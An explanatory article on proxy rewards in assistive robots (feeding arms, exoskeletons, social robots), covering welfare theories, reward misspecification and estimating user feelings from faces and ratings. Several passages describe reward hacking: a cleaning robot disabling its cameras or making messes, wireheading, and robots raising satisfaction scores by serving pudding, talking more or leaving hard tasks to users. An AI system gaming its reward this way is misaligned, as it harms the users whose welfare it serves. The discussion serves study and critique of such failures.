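# Proxy rewards in assistive robots that learn from user satisfaction

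## Assistive robots, rewards and the user's welfare

An assistive robot helps a person do, learn or recover something, through physical contact or social interaction. Some of these robots learn from their users, adjusting their behaviour to raise a computed estimate of how satisfied, engaged or comfortable the user is. The help is meant to serve the user's welfare, which is how well things go for that person overall, including their health, their abilities and their control over their own life. No sensor can measure welfare, so engineers use the estimate as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. A robot can raise the proxy without helping anyone, and sometimes while doing harm. Computer scientists call the harmful case reward hacking.

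### What the robots do and why they must adapt

*Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) divides assistive robots by how they help. Physically assistive robots act on the user's body or on objects. Feeding arms carry food to the mouth, and wheelchair-mounted arms fetch things and open doors. Exoskeletons are powered frames worn to support or strengthen the limbs, and rehabilitation machines guide a weak arm or leg as the patient relearns to use it. Socially assistive robots help through conversation, gesture and encouragement. They take part in autism therapy for children, keep older people company, coach people through exercise or tutor pupils.

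Some of these robots have been used outside the laboratory, though so far in small numbers. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests with eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves, and with a man with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who used the robot to eat at home. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues tested a feeding system in the homes of two care recipients for three meals each (*FEAST*, 2025).

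No fixed setting suits everyone. Nanavati and colleagues collected findings that people differ in the bite size, timing and speed they like from a feeding robot, and that the same person's preferences change depending on who else is at the table. People with more mobility prefer a different way of telling a robotic arm what to pick up than people with less. Users of a robotic walker want different support depending on how impaired they are. An exoskeleton has to fit its wearer's gait. In rehabilitation, a patient's strength should change from week to week, so support that was right at first can later be too much. For tutors and companions, Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, point out that needs and preferences keep changing, and that writing rules by hand to keep up with them takes a lot of work.

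A robot can adapt to its user without a reward. In FEAST, the user states a preference in speech or text, and a language model turns it into changes to the robot's program. Other robots infer what the user needs. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding system in which wearable sensors pick up cues such as head movements, chewing and speech, and a learned model uses them to predict when the person is ready for the next bite. The user sets a threshold for how assertive the robot should be. Proxies become a serious problem when the robot also learns by trial and error which of its actions produce the best reaction.

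### Learning from reward

That kind of trial-and-error learning is called reinforcement learning. At each step, the robot has a description of the current situation, called the state. It chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the robot's software computes a number called the reward. The designer decides how to compute this number. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. The robot learns by changing its policy so that it collects more reward over time.

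Akalin and Loutfi give the standard formal description, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: the set of possible states, the set of possible actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total that the robot tries to make large is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Since the outcomes are uncertain, the algorithm maximises the expected value of G.

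The discount factor, γ, matters a good deal for a robot that helps the same person for months. Suppose a feeding robot makes 30 offers per meal, three meals a day, and γ is 0.999. A frown ten offers from now keeps 99 per cent of its weight, while a loss of arm strength that shows up after 90 days, or 8,100 offers, has a weight of about 0.0003. So even if a designer managed to put the loss into the reward, it would hardly affect what the robot learned.

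Akalin and Loutfi describe the robot's goal as optimising a performance metric, "such as user satisfaction", and their survey includes robots whose rewards come from speech, touch and emotional expression, or from engagement, comfort and attention. All of these are proxies for the true reward, which would score the robot's behaviour exactly as the user's welfare requires, but which nobody has access to. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) explain that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. Their example is a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but measure clicks and viewing time.

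Designers also rely on proxy rewards because assessing a user's welfare takes time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose reward would ideally reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designer settles for something like whether the user seems happy when they see the office. A feeding robot has the same problem, because it needs a reward after every spoonful and no doctor or relative is going to assess the user's welfare 90 times a day.

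### From welfare to policy and back

The route from what matters to what the robot does has several links:

welfare → satisfaction → signal → estimate → reward → policy → the user again

Suppose Anna has had a stroke. Her right arm is weak, but she can still lift a spoon with effort, and practice may restore some of the arm's strength. She eats with the help of a robot arm that learns from her reactions.

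Her welfare includes eating enough, recovering the use of her arm, enjoying dinner with her family and deciding things for herself. Her satisfaction is narrower because it is only her favourable judgement or feeling about the help at a given time, such as just after a bite. The robot cannot observe her welfare or her satisfaction. Its signals are the camera image of her face, the time she takes to open her mouth, and the rating she gives by pressing a button at the end of a meal. The software uses these to estimate her contentment on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is the average estimate over the ten seconds after each bite, minus a penalty if she refuses the food. The robot uses thousands of these rewards to learn a policy for when to offer food, how much to offer, and whether to wait while she tries with her own hand.

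Each step from Anna's welfare to the robot's behavior can fail separately. Anna may be pleased with help that leads her to lose the use of her arm. She may smile out of politeness. The stroke may have weakened one side of her face, so that the software mistakes a contented expression for a sour one. The ten-second window for measuring her reaction misses a stomach ache an hour later. Even with an accurate estimate of her satisfaction, the learning algorithm may come to favor pudding over vegetables because pudding gets better reactions.

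The last arrow makes the system harder to study because the policy changes what Anna eats, how often she uses her arm, what she expects from a meal and perhaps how she reacts to the robot. The next round of signals therefore comes from a person the robot has already influenced, and a rising score could mean that the robot has learned to suit her or that she has got used to it.

### Three accounts of welfare

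Everything in the chain depends on its first term, welfare, and philosophers disagree about what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts the main theories into three groups.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. This view is the most convenient for an engineer, because good estimates of how pleasant Anna's experience is, added up over her whole life, would then track her welfare. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked without your knowing that they were unreal. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake. An assistive version would be a rehabilitation machine that secretly does the lifting while the patient believes that her arm is recovering. If she never finds out and enjoys every session, a hedonist has to say that the deception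 in itself did not harm her. Some hedonists accept that conclusion, and according to the encyclopedia entry, this one thought experiment is not enough reason to dismiss them.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Economists like this view because choices can reveal what people prefer. Derek Parfit challenged the idea of simply counting fulfilled desires by imagining a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it would add a fulfilled desire to each day, but it is hard to believe that this would make anyone's life better. Similarly, a robot could make its user reliant on prompt help and then provide it, fulfilling a desire the robot had created. Desire theorists have replied by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by asking what the person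 would want if fully informed.

On objective list theories, some things are good for a person, and not just because they are pleasant or wanted. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and for assistive robots, health and independence are obvious candidates. Critics find this élitist, since it implies that something can be good for Anna even if she neither enjoys nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when they also please her or satisfy her desires. Another is to add autonomy to the list, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way.

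Suppose Anna's robot can either feed her every bite or wait for a minute while she struggles with the spoon, and that struggling is unpleasant but slowly restores her arm. A hedonist who considers only tonight's dinner will favour feeding her, but one who considers the next ten years may not, depending on how much she would enjoy using her arm again. For a desire theorist, the choice depends on whether her desire to finish her soup before it goes cold has priority over her desire to live alone again by the summer. On an objective-list theory, recovery is a reason to wait, but if Anna has told the robot to feed her, autonomy is a reason to do so.

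More help is sometimes better for the user. If Anna's condition were progressive and practice could restore nothing, the minute of struggle would do her little good, and she might have better uses for her energy. Nanavati and colleagues cite a study of robot-assisted feeding in which people with more severe mobility impairments preferred the robot to do more on its own. An account of welfare also doesn't settle what a robot may do to people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, someone can think that health is good for you whether you want it or not and still oppose all paternalistic interference.

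A designer can build an assistive robot without first settling what a user's welfare consists of, but any choice of reward assumes an answer. Rewarding the robot for the user's momentary contentment assumes a rather crude hedonism.

### How a reward can be wrong

A designer with a settled view of welfare can still write the wrong reward. Pan and colleagues sort these errors into three kinds and illustrate them with traffic control. All three also apply to assistive robots.

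The first is misweighting, where the proxy includes the right things but in the wrong proportions. Suppose the true reward for one of Anna's meals is the number of bites she eats minus ten for every coughing fit, but the designer's proxy subtracts only one per fit. A faster pace that adds four bites and one coughing fit raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true reward by 6.

An ontological error occurs when the proxy uses the wrong measure for the right concept. Pan and colleagues give the example of measuring congestion by the average speed of cars when what matters is commute time. A rehabilitation machine might measure recovery by how smoothly the arm moves, but the easiest way to produce smooth movement is for the machine to move the arm itself. Nanavati and colleagues criticise a similar problem in evaluations of physically assistive robots. Papers often assume that users want the robot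 to optimise whatever the researchers measure, such as accuracy or efficiency, but earlier studies found that this isn't always so.

In an error of scope, the measure may be fine but covers too little. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets. A tutoring robot whose reward counts correct answers within the lesson misses what the pupil has forgotten a month later. Pan and colleagues note that a designer may define the scope too narrowly in time or space, and for assistive robots it makes sense to add people. An exoskeleton tuned on healthy volunteers may serve a stroke patient badly. This is a real concern because half of the 87 papers in Nanavati and colleagues' review involved no participants with disabilities.

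A wrong reward does little damage until a learning algorithm starts looking for the behaviour that maximises it. Amodei and colleagues, an early source for the term "reward hacking", used it for cases in which an easy solution formally maximises the designer's objective but goes against what the designer intended. For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its cameras, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) later defined the idea mathematically.

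Amodei and colleagues presented reward hacking as a generalisation of an older idea, wireheading, in which a system tampers with the mechanism that measures its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to experiments from 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. Amodei and colleagues worried most about set-ups in which a human is part of the reward mechanism, because the system then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get its reward. Every robot that learns from its user's satisfaction is such a set-up, but how far it could act on the incentive depends on the actions available to it. A feeding arm that controls only a spoon has few means of coercion, but it could still raise the user's satisfaction by serving pudding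 first.

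## Comfort, performance and control as measures of good assistance

Even a robot that could read its user's satisfaction without error might be pursuing the wrong goal. People's satisfaction with help, their task performance and their physical effort are different quantities, and an adjustment that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. This is easiest to see in physical assistance, where researchers can measure each quantity fairly directly. They can ask an exoskeleton wearer which setting she prefers, time a robot arm as it fetches a cup, and calculate a person's energy use from his breath.

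### Tuning an exoskeleton on energy use

The usual measure of a good walking exoskeleton is metabolic cost, the energy the wearer's body uses to walk. Engineers often fit the device to each wearer's gait by putting a human in the loop, which means the wearer's reactions guide the adjustments while she walks.

Poggensee and Collins describe one such procedure in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*. Their ankle exoskeletons applied a torque, or turning force, with each stride. Four numbers set its pattern: the strength of the peak, the timing of the peak, the rise time and the fall time. The wearer walked on a treadmill for two minutes with each of several patterns while a computer estimated her energy use. An algorithm ranked the patterns by energy use, shifted its estimate of the best pattern towards those with the lowest use, and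 drew a new batch around that estimate. One round took about 18 minutes. The proxy reward was, in effect, the negative of the wearer's energy use.

Fifteen healthy young adults who had never used an exoskeleton trained with one over five days. In the most successful group, customised assistance cut metabolic energy use by 39 per cent compared with wearing the device switched off. A generic assistance pattern cut it by 10 per cent before training and 31 per cent afterwards, so much of the benefit came from people learning to walk with the machine. This learning took an average of 109 minutes of assisted walking, longer than most exoskeleton experiments last.

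Engineers still aim to reduce the wearer's energy use. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) describes a hip exoskeleton whose controller learned from a metabolic reward. In eight walkers, its assistance lowered the net metabolic rate by 18.3 per cent compared with carrying the hardware unassisted. Only six of the eight had a lower rate than when they wore no exoskeleton.

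Whether energy use is a good proxy depends on what the wearer wants from the device. Newman (2022), in *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, reports a University of Michigan team's view that saving energy may be valuable to people who have to walk long distances, but that in daily life a wearer may care more about comfort, balance or stability. A gait that saves 15 per cent of a wearer's energy but feels precarious is a bad one if her main worry is falling.

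### Letting the wearer choose

An alternative to measuring energy use is to ask wearers what they prefer. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) did this in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* with Atalante, an exoskeleton that does the walking for its wearer. They also recorded metabolic cost, which can be a useful measure for other exoskeletons, but they couldn't infer wearers' preferences from it because the wearers didn't have to put any effort into walking.

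Their method relies on comparisons, since people find it easier to tell which of two walks felt better than to give either one a score. After each trial the wearer compares it with the one before, and she can also suggest a change, such as a longer step. The algorithm assumes that each gait has a hidden utility for her, written f, and that her impression of a gait is its utility plus some random noise of typical size σ. The probability that she prefers gait a to gait b is then

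P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If the gaits are equally good for her, she picks a half the time. If a is better by exactly σ, she picks it 76 per cent of the time. Each answer updates the estimate of f, and the algorithm uses the estimate to choose the next gait.

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then walked with three gaits that the algorithm had rated high, middling and low in utility, without knowing which was which, and all three ranked the gaits in the order the algorithm predicted. So the method recovered what these wearers liked. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) later tested more gait settings and found that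 preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic the gait was, but that the underlying utilities differed from person to person.

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), twelve people new to exoskeletons and twelve who knew them well, none of them disabled, tuned a pair of ankle exoskeletons to their own preference while walking. According to Newman, they used a touch screen showing a blank grid, where moving in one direction changed the strength of the torque and moving in the other changed its timing. Nobody told them what the directions meant, but the novices still settled on a setting in about 1 minute 45 seconds on average, and participants identified their preferences reliably by feel alone. Height and weight, which experts commonly use to tune such devices, had no effect on the settings people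 preferred.

However, their preferences changed with experience. The novices wanted more assistance as the experiment went on, and people already familiar with exoskeletons wanted much more than the novices did. So a preference that is repeatable over an afternoon can still poorly predict what the same person will want next month.

The Michigan team did not determine how preferred settings affect the wearer's energy use. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured preferred settings, energy use and the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's own movements. Eleven people without gait impairments used a thumbstick to adjust when a hip exoskeleton pushed their legs forwards and backwards. They took about 11 minutes to find a setting they liked. With that setting, their metabolic energy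 use was 16.6 per cent lower than with the device worn but inactive, and at least 12 per cent lower for every participant.

In this case, comfort and economy did not conflict, but the energy measurements could not have identified the preferred settings. When Schäfer and colleagues shifted any one of the timings by up to 8 per cent of a stride, the energy saving did not change significantly. The timings people chose differed between individuals by as much as 22.5 per cent of a stride. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the wearers were also considering factors such as comfort.

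The sense of agency, by contrast, fell for ten of the eleven wearers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.80 with the device inactive and 0.49 with the preferred assistance. The wearers could adjust only the timing of the assistance, not its strength, so they could not choose a gentler push to feel more in control. Their preference therefore does not show that they decided to trade control for easier walking. A rating of the preferred setting would have hidden the loss of agency, because every setting they could choose had the same strength.

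In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tuned a hip exoskeleton to users' preferences and then measured its physical effects. After 20 rounds of comparisons over six control settings, metabolic cost was about 15 per cent lower than in unassisted walking, and heart rate was 6 to 8 per cent lower. Results like these support preference-based tuning, but they compare the preferred assistance with no assistance. They don't show how much more energy the same people would have saved with a setting chosen to save energy, or whether they would have strongly disliked it.

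### Who controls the robot arm

The gap between performance and satisfaction is wider with robot arms. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports a three-week study of ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the six test objects unaided. Kim and colleagues randomly divided them into two groups. One group steered the gripper manually, commanding each movement and rotation. The other group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm grasped it automatically. Each participant had one session a week, lasting one to two hours and observed by an occupational therapist.

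The researchers recorded how long each task took and how many commands it needed. Each person then filled in a questionnaire, scored from −3 to +3, about the device's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem. The autonomous group finished faster and with fewer commands, but its average score was 2.00, against 2.19 for the manual group. Kim and colleagues had expected the autonomous group to be more satisfied because it performed better. The manual group scored higher on competence and adaptability, and the autonomous group slightly higher on self-esteem.

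That gap is weak evidence because it is small, Kim and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance, and each person used only one of the modes, so nobody could compare the two. The trial does show that a clear advantage in speed and effort did not produce a visible advantage in satisfaction. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), which appears to be a fuller report of the same trial, reaches the same conclusion. It reports that the two groups' completion times were comparable by the end because the manual users had become faster with practice. The autonomous mode still took significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

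In the 2010 report, satisfaction among the autonomous users fell steeply as the number of commands rose (a correlation of −0.90). Among the manual users the correlation was only −0.30 and not significant. These figures are rough because the study had so few people, but they fit the common observation that people forgive their own fumbling more readily than a machine's. If that holds generally, a wasted minute lowers a robot's reward more when the robot is doing the work than when the user is. A robot that learned from satisfaction alone could then get more reward by leaving difficult tasks to the user.

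In exit interviews, participants said they could see the benefits of the robot's autonomy, but they liked manual control because they were satisfied with being in charge.

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people choose how much to be in charge. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, moved a robot arm towards objects with a joystick while software helped. The arm followed a blend of the two commands:

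u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the human's command, u_r is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the user does everything) to 1 (the robot does everything). The share grew as the software became more confident about which object the user wanted. Users could say "more" or "less", and an operator then adjusted the confidence required before the robot began helping, how quickly its share grew and the maximum share it could reach.

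An engineer would normally specify a cost function, a formula for what the system should minimise, such as time or effort. Gopinath and colleagues deliberately did not specify one. Each user tried the task with no assistance and then with low, medium and high assistance, and kept adjusting the level until satisfied, which took about ten minutes. In 7 of the 34 rounds of tuning across two tasks, the user's chosen level was slower than maximum assistance by at least one standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average). In 14, it needed more switches between joystick modes, a sign of extra effort.

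Gopinath and colleagues infer that users were not simply minimising time or effort, but the counts alone are weak support for this. With three trials at each level, the chosen level would trail by a standard error in roughly seven or eight of 34 rounds by chance, even if the two levels worked equally well. How users readjusted the assistance for the second task is better evidence. Uninjured users asked for less help, although their performance got worse, while users with spinal cord injuries asked for more and got faster. Both shifts were statistically significant, though one is based on four people.

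The two groups may have split because they wanted different things from the arm, or because the injured users found the joystick harder to use. Either way, a designer who tuned the system on uninjured volunteers would have made it worse for the people who need it.

### How far to trust the user's judgement

These results have left researchers disagreeing about how to interpret a user's rating. Some think the rating settles which help is good, because good help is whatever the user prefers after trying the options. Others treat the rating as evidence of which help is good, and note that it may be mistaken and changes as the user learns.

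The best argument for the first view is that comfort, effort, speed, stability and control all matter but conflict, and the person wearing the machine has a better claim to decide how much each one counts than the person who programmed it. Schäfer and colleagues point out that engineers would still have to choose these weights even if they knew and could measure every relevant factor. The wearer's choice also carries information that nobody else has. The wearers in Ingraham's experiment reliably found their preferred settings without knowing what they were adjusting, and an expert going by their height and weight would have missed those settings.

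People also have to use an exoskeleton for it to help them, however good its metabolic results are. Elliott Rouse, one of Ingraham's co-authors, says in ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* that people probably won't experience an improvement as a benefit if they can't perceive it.

Removing manual control is also open to the charge of paternalism. The participants in the 2010 trial had been injured nearly 17 years earlier on average, and most could not pick up a cup by themselves. For someone in that position, steering the gripper may be a large part of the robot's value. A designer who counts seconds and clicks will see manual control as inefficient and remove it. If the designer claims this makes the user better off when she says otherwise, the designer is replacing her priorities with their own in a matter that concerns her body and her kitchen.

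Defenders of the second view can accept most of this and still point to Poggensee and Collins. Many of their participants disliked the assistance at first and found the generic torque too strong, but by the end they liked the assistance more and were more comfortable with the torque. If the algorithm had followed their opinions on the first day, it might well have turned the torque down and kept them from discovering what they could do with it.

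Unfamiliarity is only part of the difficulty, because people also change how they move in response to a device. The review *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* describes an experiment in which runners wore a spring between their legs. Swinging the legs took less energy, as the designers intended, but the runners also began taking shorter, quicker steps, which saved more energy. A user's first impression can't reflect this kind of benefit, because much of it depends on an adaptation that hasn't happened yet. Rouse's remark about perception also bears on harms, since a device can harm users without their feeling it. In rehabilitation, for example, a patient using a comfortable machine can gradually make less effort without noticing.

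The wearers who changed their minds did so without an expert overruling them. If their later preferences were better informed, the lesson may just be that a practised judgement counts for more than a first reaction. This is close to the desire theorist's idea that what matters is what a person would want if fully informed. But sometimes people have merely got used to something. In Poggensee and Collins's experiment, people's energy use fell over the same period, which suggests that they were learning, though nobody measured their preferences systematically. The novices in Ingraham's experiment also came to want more assistance, but finding out whether they had become more skilled or more reliant requires measuring something other than preference.

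The second view seems right that a rating is evidence. The charge of paternalism has force instead against taking the decision away from the user because her judgement might be wrong. Suppose Anna's feeding robot pauses so that she can try the spoon herself, and on the first evening she hates it. Her therapist can say that it may feel different in a fortnight and ask her to keep trying, and Anna can agree or refuse. A robot that learns from her reactions doesn't have this conversation with her. If its designer has programmed it to discount early complaints, it overrules her without telling her. If it follows every reaction, it will drop the pauses within a few meals, before she can find out whether they help.

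## Estimating how a user feels from face, body and ratings

A robot that follows its user's reactions must first recognise them. Anna's feeding robot does this by turning camera images and occasional button presses into a single number.

### From camera image to score

The software first finds Anna's face in each image and measures features such as the angle of her head, the direction of her gaze and the activity of her facial action units, which are small muscle movements like lowering the eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, takes a second or two of these measurements and outputs a probability for each of several labels. The designer's formula then turns the probabilities into a score. If the classifier outputs 0.6 for "content", 0.3 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "unhappy", and the formula gives these labels the values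 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 0.75.

Other signals go through similar steps. The features might be pitch and loudness for voice, or how far the user leans towards the robot for posture. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats, which happens with excitement as well as fear. It therefore gives some idea of how aroused the user is, but not of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. A rating needs no classifier because the user supplies the number, but users won't want to rate every spoonful.

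The score's meaning depends on the labels. A label of "content" could mean that an actor posed a smile, that an observer thought the person looked happy, or that the person pressed a button to say so. None of these is quite the same as satisfaction. Three experiments published in 2020 used three different labels: money, a key press and an observer's judgement. Their accuracy figures are out of date, but they show how much the choice of label matters.

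### Faces as evidence of gains and losses

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied implicit feedback, the reactions people give without meaning to instruct anyone. They asked whether a face shows that something good or bad has just happened, rather than which emotion it expresses.

The researchers recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, gave each of them $12 in poker chips and had them watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The viewer gained $6 when the taxi picked up a passenger, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. The taxi kept switching between good and bad goals, so viewers had plenty to react to. They knew that a camera was recording their reactions "for research purposes", but not that a machine would learn from them. The payments gave every event a known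 value, which designers of assistive robots don't have.

The six researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched each viewer's face next to a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. Five of the six did better than chance on average, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers then trained a neural network on head movements and facial action units to predict how likely each event was to be worth +6, −1 or −5. They combined the predictions over an episode to find the most probable ranking of the objects, and compared it with the true ranking using Kendall's τ. This measure is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for guesses. On episodes not used for training, the network did significantly better than guessing (p = 0.002). This result is modest because three objects have only six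 possible rankings and the network had trained on other episodes from the same people.

Single gestures hardly distinguished a $1 loss from a $5 loss. Anna's robot might similarly be able to tell from her face that something went wrong, but not whether she had disliked a mouthful or was starting to choke. The reactions contained some information about what had just happened, but networks trained to predict how good each move was in the long run did no better than always predicting the average.

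In a live test, ten new viewers watched a taxi that used their reactions to update its estimate of what each object was worth. The taxi earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven sessions, the most probable ranking of the objects by its final estimate led to optimal driving, but it settled on such rankings with little uncertainty in only three. The result is preliminary because the pandemic forced the researchers to run the test at home with unpaid friends, who had no money at stake in how the taxi performed.

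Cui and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm that sorted cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original viewers gained $2 for each can it recycled and lost $1 for each wrong item. A simplified network, trained only on the taxi game, scored eight arm movements by how positive the viewers' faces looked. Its ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking by payoff (τ = 0.70), so the training carried over to a different task, at least for the same people. But that figure averages several viewers' reactions to each movement, and a feeding robot would have only one user's reactions.

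### Predicting a key press from a face

Money is a convenient label because nearly everyone wants it, but *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) used people's own ratings instead. At a science museum in Amsterdam, visitors aged 6 to 72 taught a computer-controlled character to play a version of Super Mario by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. They pressed the keys often at first and then much less, which is one reason researchers would like to use facial expressions.

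The researchers kept data from 498 trainers but later discarded 31 people's videos for reasons such as talking and chewing gum. A neural network received two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses and predicted which key the person had pressed. For people it had not trained on, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 70 per cent among trainers told that their expressions would also teach the character, 73 per cent among those who competed with family or friends on a leaderboard, and 78 per cent among those who were told this and also competed.

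The higher figures came from people who were exaggerating or excited, so 66 per cent is the best guide to how well such a network would have read someone who was getting on with a task. Even that may be too high, because the network only classified moments when the person had already decided to give feedback, and none of the many moments when a user is thinking about something else.

Li and colleagues considered the method unready for live training, so they replayed the recorded sessions with predicted feedback in place of the key presses. In three of the four conditions, the character learned only a little better than it did from random feedback. In the condition with the most accurate predictions, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every sign was correct. A classifier that is right two times out of three can therefore still be nearly useless for training.

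### A month at home with seven children

Both of those experiments were short. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (2020), Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues followed seven autistic children, aged about four to seven, who played maths games at home for a month with a small robot called Kiwi. They wanted to estimate engagement, which is broadly how attentive and active a user is during an interaction. A trained observer labelled a child as engaged when the child was paying full attention, responding immediately to the robot or asking someone in the room for help. Other observers checked a fifth of the data and mostly agreed.

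The classifier used features of each child's face, gaze, head position and voice, as well as their performance in the games. Visual features alone were far more useful than sound or game performance alone, perhaps because the microphones also picked up televisions, pets and lawn mowers.

Classifiers trained on data from other children scored about 90 per cent on AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random engaged moment above a random disengaged one. Classifiers trained on the first tenth of a child's own month of data scored 77 per cent, and those trained on the first half scored 87 per cent.

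Despite these scores, the classifiers missed many of the moments when a child was disengaged. Those trained on other children detected 61 per cent of these moments, and those trained on the child's own earlier sessions detected 45 per cent. The children were disengaged 35 per cent of the time on average, or 21 minutes in every hour, so a robot with the 45 per cent detection rate would miss more than 11 of those minutes. An engagement reward based on these estimates would often miss disengagement, which is what a tutor most needs to notice.

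When the researchers instead trained on random moments from all the children and sessions, detection rose to 82 per cent. No robot could do this in practice, because it would need labelled examples from sessions that hadn't happened yet. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from differences between children and changes over time. Every child became less engaged during the month, and one was engaged 82 per cent of the time in the first tenth of the data but 19 per cent in the last. The camera also kept moving, since parents sometimes turned it to face the floor during breaks.

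Using recorded data, Jain and colleagues found that the estimates could still be useful for deciding when to win back a child's attention. If the robot, Kiwi, had acted whenever the average estimated probability of engagement over three seconds fell below 0.35, it would have responded to 73 per cent of the long periods of disengagement and interrupted 15 per cent of the periods of engagement. Kiwi did not use the estimates during the sessions.

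With only seven features, AUROC scores were within five percentage points of those with all features. None of the seven was a facial expression, and one was the time since the robot had last spoken. The children were more engaged soon after the robot spoke, so this feature is reasonable for predicting engagement, but a robot rewarded for the estimate could raise it just by talking more.

### Smiles and wrong signs

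The simplest way to turn a facial expression into a reward is to count a smile as approval. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) did this in *DQN-TAMER* with a small robot car learning its way through a maze. The car received +1 when the software classified the watching person's expression as happy, and −1 when it classified the expression as anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness.

But people also smile when things go wrong. Smiles were among the most common reactions in Cui and colleagues' taxi game, but they did not correlate strongly with gains or losses. Frowns and nods were more informative. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught a humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey while it made deliberate errors. They smiled an average of 0.15 times per demonstration with a mistake and 0.07 times per correct one. They also nodded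 more during mistakes, although the paper's discussion associates smiles and nods with correct dancing. Frowns and head shakes were more common during mistakes, as expected. The sample is too small to show how often a smile means amusement, but the results are a poor basis for counting every smile as praise.

People also differed greatly in how much they showed their feelings. Three of the 11 barely reacted, even to mistakes they had noticed. One participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot it had danced correctly.

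In Arakawa and colleagues' demonstration, the classifier gave feedback with the wrong sign about 15 per cent of the time, and the car still learned the maze. Part of the explanation is statistical. If each piece of feedback is +1 or −1 and a proportion ε of it flips at random, then

measured mean = (1 − 2ε) × true mean

With ε = 0.15, every average shrinks to 70 per cent of its true value, but the best action still has the highest average. At the 34 per cent error rate in Li and colleagues' plain condition, the averages shrink to 32 per cent. The robot then needs far more feedback to tell good actions from bad ones, but with enough feedback it would still rank them correctly.

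This reassurance fails if the errors depend on what the robot does. Suppose Anna is content in 60 per cent of moments when the robot feeds her and 70 per cent when it waits for her to use the spoon. Her face tenses with effort and concentration when she lifts the spoon. If the classifier mistakes 40 per cent of her content moments with the spoon for anger and makes no other errors, waiting scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for feeding. The robot therefore learns to feed her, and more data makes it more certain of this wrong conclusion.

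The car also received a reward for reaching the exit. Its algorithm, DQN-TAMER, learned from that reward and from the person's face separately, and gradually gave the face less weight. In simulations where human feedback was delayed, was infrequent or stopped partway through, this combination outperformed an algorithm that used human feedback alone. A robot that learns only from its estimates of Anna's feelings has no other source of information for correcting those estimates.

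### Older and disabled users

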